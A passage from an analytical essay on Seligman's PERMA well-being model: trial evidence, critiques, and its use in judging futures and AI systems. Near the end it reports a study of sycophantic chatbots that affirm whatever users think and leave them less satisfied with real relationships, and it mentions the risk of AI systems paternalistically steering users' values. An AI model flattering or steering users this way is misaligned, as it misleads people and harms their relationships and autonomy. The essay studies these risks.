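This is some evidence that the exercises differ, but it doesn't answer Seligman's question, because Gander and colleagues report effects on happiness and depression, not on the five elements. The meaning exercise may have raised meaning, or it may have improved people's mood. They measured all five elements in an earlier pilot with 51 people. Scores rose on all five among people who wrote about all five for a week, but only on relationships in a control group who described a route they had to take that day. Because the first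 group worked on all five elements at once, the pilot doesn't show whether an exercise for one element raises that element in particular.

Seligman's coaching analogy also suggests working on one's weakest element. Gander and colleagues' results give little support for this. The meaning exercise made people happier only if they already scored high on meaning. Gander and colleagues tested many such combinations and declined to interpret this result, which could be due to chance. They also describe a similar trial of 218 people, in which Giannopoulos and Vella-Brodrick found that people high in pleasure or engagement gained more from exercises on other elements, but found no such pattern for meaning. *Understanding psychological flourishing across the lifespan*, a more favourable review, reports that PERMA-based programmes in education improve student well-being, especially when teachers or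 researchers tailor them to students' needs. That is a reason to try tailoring, but a rise in general well-being doesn't show that each element responds separately.

Wilkie, Fisher and colleagues (2026) found larger effects in *A systematic review and network meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials*. They combined 183 trials with 22,811 adults, and compared treatments directly and through the control groups that the trials had in common. The effects below are in standard deviations, relative to people who received no intervention, were on a waiting list or received their usual treatment.

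| Intervention | Effect on well-being | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Single positive psychology exercise | 0.41 | 0.23 to 0.58 |
| Several positive psychology exercises combined | 0.31 | 0.04 to 0.58 |
| Mindfulness | 0.44 | 0.35 to 0.54 |
| Physical exercise | 0.42 | 0.26 to 0.57 |
| Nature-based programmes | 0.05 | −0.38 to 0.47 |

An effect of 0.41 would put the average participant above about 66 percent of the control group. That is much more than Gander and colleagues found, perhaps because they gave their control group a plausible exercise too, whereas people on a waiting list don't expect to feel better. Wilkie and colleagues also rated 60 percent of the trials at high risk of bias and found signs that small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. When they excluded the high-risk trials, combined positive psychology exercises no longer had a significant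 effect (0.26, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.63). Most trials measured only the immediate result.

Even if the effects are real, they aren't specific to PERMA. Wilkie and colleagues found no significant difference between positive psychology exercises, mindfulness and physical exercise. They also analysed only one well-being outcome per trial, so their averages can't show whether any treatment raised a particular element.

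Studies that follow people over time can also help separate the elements. Seligman suggests checking whether PERMA predicts later SWB better than current SWB does alone. Rice (2020), in *Measuring Well-Being*, surveyed 601 people twice, a month apart, and compared four models of well-being, including PERMA and SWB. None predicted substantially better than the others, and Rice concluded that they "may be statistically interchangeable".

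The evidence is more encouraging for relationships. *Life satisfaction in emerging adulthood* reports a study that surveyed young adults three times. People who had one standard deviation more social support at one survey had higher life satisfaction at the next, by about 0.22 standard deviations from the first survey to the second and 0.20 from the second to the third, after accounting for how satisfied they already were. Earlier life satisfaction didn't predict later support. This fits the idea that relationships help to produce satisfaction, but this type of model can mix lasting differences between people with changes within one person's life. The study also measured social support rather than PERMA's relationships element, and it doesn't show whether support affects satisfaction more than it affects meaning or engagement.

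### Parts of well-being or causes of it?

A "building block" can be a part of something, as a fastball is part of pitching, or a cause of it, as a strong arm is a cause of good pitching. Seligman treats the elements as parts when he compares them to pitches, as he did in 2011 when he compared them to the temperature and humidity that make up the weather. But if the elements lead along a "final common path" to subjective well-being (SWB), they are causes of it.

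Whether accomplishment is part of well-being or only a cause of it changes which evidence matters. If it is a part, it makes a life go better even when satisfaction stays the same, so a trial that finds no rise in satisfaction doesn't count against it. If it is only a cause, that result matters a lot. Seligman would also have no reason to require that people seek the elements for their own sake if they were only causes. Running could then be on the list even if everyone hated it, as long as it made them happier afterwards. But Goodman and colleagues point out that researchers who count accomplishment as part of well-being can't then treat it as a predictor of well-being.

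Some of PERMA's critics, including Goodman and Kashdan, have since helped to draw up a list of the dimensions of well-being. They were among the researchers on *A Delphi consensus study on the dimensions of positive mental health* (Iasiello, Van Agteren and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 122 experts from 11 disciplines in three rounds. Kashdan reports in *Our Solution to Managing an Absurd 196 Dimensions of Well-Being* that 19 dimensions won at least 75 percent agreement. They include close counterparts of all five PERMA elements. Meaning, connection and happiness won over 90 percent, while engagement and achievement won less. The experts left out income and physical health, which Kashdan describes as conditions that help to produce well-being but aren't part of it.

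Life satisfaction is also on the list, as one item beside meaning and connection rather than as the result they produce. This is closer to what Seligman wrote in 2011 than to what he conceded in 2018. A vote can't settle what makes a life go well, and Kashdan notes that the panel was 83.6 percent White and mostly from wealthy Western countries. But if Seligman had picked his five elements arbitrarily from 196, it would be surprising to find all of them on a list of 19 that his critics helped to compile. Many of the experts had probably read Seligman, though, which may explain part of the agreement.

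## Using PERMA as a checklist for good futures, including those shaped by AI

A list of what makes a life go well can also serve as a checklist for judging possible futures. Seligman (2011) proposed this use himself in *PERMA*, a short essay for the website Edge, published the same year as *Flourish*. He complains that scientists usually predict dystopias, such as nuclear war and energy shortages. He argues that the future is more likely to go well if people think about it systematically, though he doesn't predict that it will. He wants them to first lay out the measurable elements of well-being and then ask how to achieve them.

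He also argues that poverty, disease, depression, aggression and ignorance make the five elements harder to achieve, but that removing them doesn't supply the elements. He cites a correlation of only about −0.35 between depression and happiness. This means differences in depression account for about 12 percent of the variation in happiness between people, so a world without depression could still contain many people who aren't very happy.

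The essay requires the elements to be exclusive, measurable independently of each other and "ideally, exhaustive". Measuring them independently has proved difficult, but exhaustiveness matters most for a checklist. A coach can work with an incomplete list because clients can still look after whatever is missing. But if a checklist for futures omits health, a world where everyone is joyful, absorbed, loved, purposeful and successful but dies at 40 would satisfy every item.

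### What PERMA leaves out

By 2018 Seligman had accepted that PERMA is not exhaustive and named health, vitality and responsibility as further candidates. Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, had already proposed a list that includes health. In *On the promotion of human flourishing* (2017), he looked for domains that people generally view as ends in themselves and that nearly everyone desires. This test is stricter than Seligman's, which requires only that many people seek an element for its own sake. Five domains met it, and VanderWeele added financial and material stability as a sixth because people need it to keep the other five, although they don't usually want it for itself.

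| PERMA | VanderWeele's six domains |
|---|---|
| Positive emotion | Happiness and life satisfaction |
| Relationships | Close social relationships |
| Meaning | Meaning and purpose |
| Engagement | No counterpart |
| Accomplishment | No counterpart |
| No counterpart | Mental and physical health |
| No counterpart | Character and virtue |
| No counterpart | Financial and material stability |

VanderWeele's domain of character and virtue includes justice, which PERMA lacks. A gang boss who enjoys his work, loses himself in it, loves his family, serves the gang loyally and beats all his rivals would score highly on PERMA. That score may be right about how well his life goes for him, which is all that a theory of well-being has to settle, but it is a poor guide to whether a future full of people like him would be good.

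Autonomy is missing from both lists, although Seligman helped write the 2012 paper that counted "authentic, autonomous behavior" as an outcome. A ruler or an AI system that skillfully chose everyone's friends and careers might produce high scores on all five elements. Seligman could answer that PERMA already assumes freedom, since its elements are what free people choose. But that only explains how he picked the elements and doesn't lower the score of a future in which nobody chooses anything.

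Neither list covers animals. A hen can feel pleasure or fear, but scoring it for accomplishment makes little sense. A future could therefore score 10 on every element for every human while billions of farm animals suffered.

Many critics complain more broadly that positive psychology treats one culture's idea of the good life as everyone's. Van Zyl, Gaffaney and colleagues, in *The critiques and criticisms of positive psychology*, counted 117 criticisms of the field in 32 publications. One of the most scathing criticisms of the field, according to *Political Philosophies and Positive Political Psychology*, is that American-style individualism pervades it and leads it to neglect social, cultural and political forces. The article replies that the field's founding manifesto named institutions as one of three pillars, alongside emotions and individual traits.

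This reply shows that the founders meant to study institutions, but the same article lists slow progress on institutions and communities among the field's main problems, and PERMA scores only individual lives. *From happiness to meaning*, a 2026 review, adds that psychologists developed PERMA and similar scales mostly with North American and Western European participants. It mentions the African idea of Ubuntu and the Latin American *buen vivir*, which place well-being in a community and its natural surroundings rather than in one person. Translating the questionnaire into more languages wouldn't fix this, because the original doesn't cover that shared kind of well-being.

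### Two futures with the same average

Even a complete list would not be enough to rank futures. Suppose someone has managed to score two futures from 0 to 10 on every element. In the first, the Resort, entertainment is superb and people spend their days absorbed in games, but few have any purpose or achieve much. In the second, the Village, everything is fairly good but nothing is excellent.

| | Positive emotion | Engagement | Relationships | Meaning | Accomplishment |
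|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resort | 10 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Village | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Both futures average 6. To choose between them, you have to decide how to combine the scores. If positive emotion counts double, for example, the Resort gets (2×10 + 9 + 5 + 3 + 3) / 6 = 40 / 6 ≈ 6.7, and the Village still gets 6.

| Rule | Resort | Village |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Positive emotion counts double | 6.7 | 6.0 |
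| Meaning counts double | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Lowest score only | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Geometric mean | 5.3 | 6.0 |

The geometric mean multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, so a very low score on any element pulls the result down. PERMA gives no reason to prefer one of these rules over another. It doesn't weight the elements, and it sets no minimum score below which high scores elsewhere can't compensate.

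VanderWeele has the same difficulty. He sees "no clear way of weighting across domains" and proposes adding up the scores until someone finds a better method. He also points out that asking people how satisfied they are with their lives has the advantage of letting them weigh the parts as they see fit. That would respect differences between people, but it brings back the single measure that Seligman abandoned in 2011. People also get used to their circumstances, so the Resort's residents might be perfectly satisfied because they had never known anything else.

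PERMA also has no rule for how well-being should be distributed among people. The Village's score of 6 for relationships might mean that everyone has fairly good relationships, or that half the residents score 9 and the other half 3. Seligman writes in the Edge essay that PERMA can measure the well-being of corporations and cities as well as individuals, but he doesn't explain how to combine the scores of the people in them.

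### Simulated success

Scores based on surveys can also be badly wrong. Suppose a woman in Nozick's experience machine believes she has written a great novel and that her friends adore her. If she filled out the PERMA-Profiler, she could honestly answer 10 to all 15 questions about the five elements, although by the theory in *Flourish* she has no real achievements or friends. Her sense of purpose comes from projects that aren't real either. A checklist based on surveys would rank a civilisation of such people highest.

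VanderWeele argues, without relying on the machine example, that feeling good about your life isn't enough. A person could be satisfied with life while being "utterly depraved", having no meaningful relationships, or depending entirely on narcotics. But his proposed questionnaire also relies on self-reports, so the woman in the machine could score high on it too.

Seligman suggested asking a husband about the marriage and a boss about the accomplishments. That check would help with the experience machine, because a person inside it would have no real husband to ask. But if subjective well-being is what ultimately matters, as Seligman suggested in 2018, the machine is an excellent future.

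### How AI researchers use such lists

In *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, an essay published in The Gradient in August 2024, Joel Lehman and Amanda Ngo, who both have backgrounds in AI, try to say what "beneficial AI" means in practice. They survey hedonism, desire theories, PERMA and several other accounts of well-being, and find no consensus. They conclude that developers don't need a consensus to start and can use "imperfect but workable measures", giving PERMA as their example, as long as they remember that the measure is not the well-being itself.

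An AI product's effect on well-being is hard to measure. A company can easily count the minutes people spend in an app, but whether the app improves their friendships depends on the rest of their lives, which the company can't see. Lehman and Ngo suggest that language models could help by interviewing users about how a product affects them.

They use PERMA more loosely than it appears. They write that human benefit must come down to "the lived experience of humans", and that psychological experience is what ultimately matters. The woman in the machine has wonderful experiences, but anyone who takes PERMA's objective side seriously would have to add that it also matters whether those experiences are true.

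In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) apply an argument much like the Edge essay's to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and goals. The researchers, at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, say the field has concentrated on preventing harm, as psychology once concentrated on mental illness. They propose also building systems that support human and ecological flourishing.

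The analogy supports their claim that avoiding harm and doing good are different goals. It gives less reason for optimism about results, since positive psychology exercises have had modest effects that are hard to tell apart from those of mindfulness or physical exercise.

Laukkonen and colleagues warn that their proposal could turn into paternalism, with an AI system pushing its users towards a narrow set of values and justifying this as kindness. They want users and communities to decide what the system should aim for. For example, one user might ask for help in living up to long-term goals, while another might want a system that just follows instructions. This approach also suits the two-futures example, where someone has to choose the weights, because if the developer chose them in secret, every user would get the developer's idea of a good life.

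The Flourishing AI Benchmark is the most developed attempt to score AI systems in this way. Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) built it for Gloo, a technology company whose audience includes churches, and describe it in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*. It uses VanderWeele's six domains and adds faith and spirituality, although VanderWeele treats religious community as a pathway to flourishing rather than one of its main components.

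The first version had 1,229 questions. Some had fixed correct answers, and others described realistic situations and asked for advice. Other language models, instructed to act as experts on each domain, graded the advice. An answer about money could also gain or lose points for what it implied about character or meaning. Hilliard and colleagues combined the domains with a geometric mean, so a model couldn't make up for bad advice in one domain with excellent advice in another. The best of the 28 models they tested scored 72 out of 100.

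In the latest results, from Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative Insights Report* (2026), the top four of 36 models scored 83 or 84. These scores don't show how much models have improved, because Gloo has since cut the benchmark to 807 questions and changed the balance between domains. The scores may not be very stable either. Between December 2025 and June 2026, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on the fixed-answer questions about character fell from 83 to 37 percent, although Gloo kept the set-up the same. Gloo also says that the models it uses as judges may change in ways it can't control.

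A more basic limitation is that the benchmark measures the quality of a model's answers, not how its users' lives go. A model could score well for excellent advice about friendship even if the user then spent every evening talking to it instead of seeing friends.

Gloo has also made a Christian version. For *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) kept the same questions and scoring method but told the judges to grade as Christian experts. Across 20 models, scores fell by about 17 points overall and by 31 points for faith. In June 2026 the best score on this version was 78, and Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative* page reports that no model reached its threshold of 90.

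Skytland and colleagues blame what they call "Procedural Secularism", in which models avoid religious commitments, put individual autonomy first and use the language of therapy. But their comparison can also be read as a warning about all such scores, because a change in the judges' idea of flourishing alone lowered the models' scores by 17 points.

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, address two of the gaps in the Resort and Village example. They want to judge AI systems and whole economies by physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. They insist that gains in one domain must not hide serious losses in another, and that the measure should account for how well-being is distributed between people. They also propose a "Return on Flourishing", which compares the well-being a project adds with its costs, its risks and what the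 same resources could have done elsewhere. They have not yet tested the framework in a trial or worked out its weights from data, and they say it isn't ready to use as a target for training AI.

Most of this work draws on VanderWeele rather than PERMA. Of these writers, only Lehman and Ngo propose PERMA as a measure. Laukkonen and colleagues take their description of flourishing from VanderWeele, the benchmark adds faith to his domains, and Ruan and colleagues start from his definition and cite Seligman's 2011 book only as background. The popularity of the concept of flourishing among AI researchers is therefore little evidence that they find PERMA in particular useful.

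### What AI might do to particular elements

One trial shows why it can help to look at PERMA's elements separately. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots that flatter users by affirming whatever they think. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day or were in a control group without one. Depending on the group, the chatbot flattered the user, stayed neutral and presented several points of view, or challenged the user.

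People who used the flattering chatbot felt better after their conversations than people who used the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, even though they didn't spend less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues' analysis suggests that these interactions seemed less satisfying by comparison, because the flattering chatbot made people feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did.

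The difference is small, and because the main comparison is with a neutral chatbot, it is evidence about flattery rather than chatbots in general. Still, with a survey only of mood after each conversation, the flattering chatbot would have looked like a success. Adding questions about relationships could have revealed the problem.

In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot and choose which to continue with, and 54.6 percent chose the flattering one. This is a problem for the idea that users should decide what AI systems aim for, at least if their first choice is treated as final. Laukkonen and colleagues could reply that they care about what people want on reflection, but a company couldn't learn that by watching what its users pick.

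It is also unclear whether a chatbot could supply the relationships element. Ruan and colleagues describe a worry that friendship involves things a chatbot can't offer, such as confiding in each other and making sacrifices. On the Profiler, feeling loved by a chatbot would count as much as feeling loved by a friend.

For meaning and accomplishment, the greater concern is the loss of paid work. Economist Betsey Stevenson's *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* considers what might happen if artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at intellectual tasks) made most jobs unnecessary. People in richer countries tend to be more satisfied with their lives, and average life satisfaction has a correlation of about .8 with the logarithm of income per person. But in a survey of 132 countries, people in poor countries were more likely to say their lives had an important purpose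 or meaning. That difference disappears after accounting for religion, so wealth may not reduce meaning, but it doesn't seem to add much either.

Stevenson finds a similar pattern within Japan, where the government surveys people about their *ikigai*, or sense of purpose in life. Ikigai rises only slightly with income and is more closely linked to volunteering and community life. A government that paid generous incomes to people without jobs might therefore keep them satisfied without giving them a purpose.

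Stevenson draws a historical comparison with housework. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners at first raised standards instead of freeing time, and American mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework in 1965. By then, many felt that the work no longer served a compelling purpose. Stevenson thinks office workers could go through something similar as AI takes over the skills they are proud of. She also cites research in which low-income workers reported more purpose after retiring, so losing a job doesn't always mean losing meaning. The effect probably depends on the job and on what else the person has to do.

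Marinescu, in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, doubts that AI will automate most jobs in the medium run, because physical work is expensive to automate. Where jobs do disappear, Marinescu expects lost income to be easier to replace than lost meaning. Marinescu draws on the philosopher John Danaher's "severance problem", which is that if machines do the work, what people do no longer makes much difference to the world, and their sense of achievement suffers.

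One advantage of PERMA over VanderWeele's list of domains, which most AI researchers use, is that PERMA includes accomplishment and his list does not. VanderWeele does count work as an important pathway to flourishing. But if people without work stayed happy, healthy, virtuous, purposeful, secure and close to their families, he would find nothing missing. Seligman would say that they also need to achieve something, though a survey would detect this lack only if they felt it.

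Seligman has been fairly cheerful about AI. According to FlexOS's *Martin Seligman on AI and Human Agency* (2026), he told a conference in March 2026 that writing stories for his grandsons with chatbots had brought "much more love" into his life, but he worried that children who leave their decisions to AI won't become competent adults.
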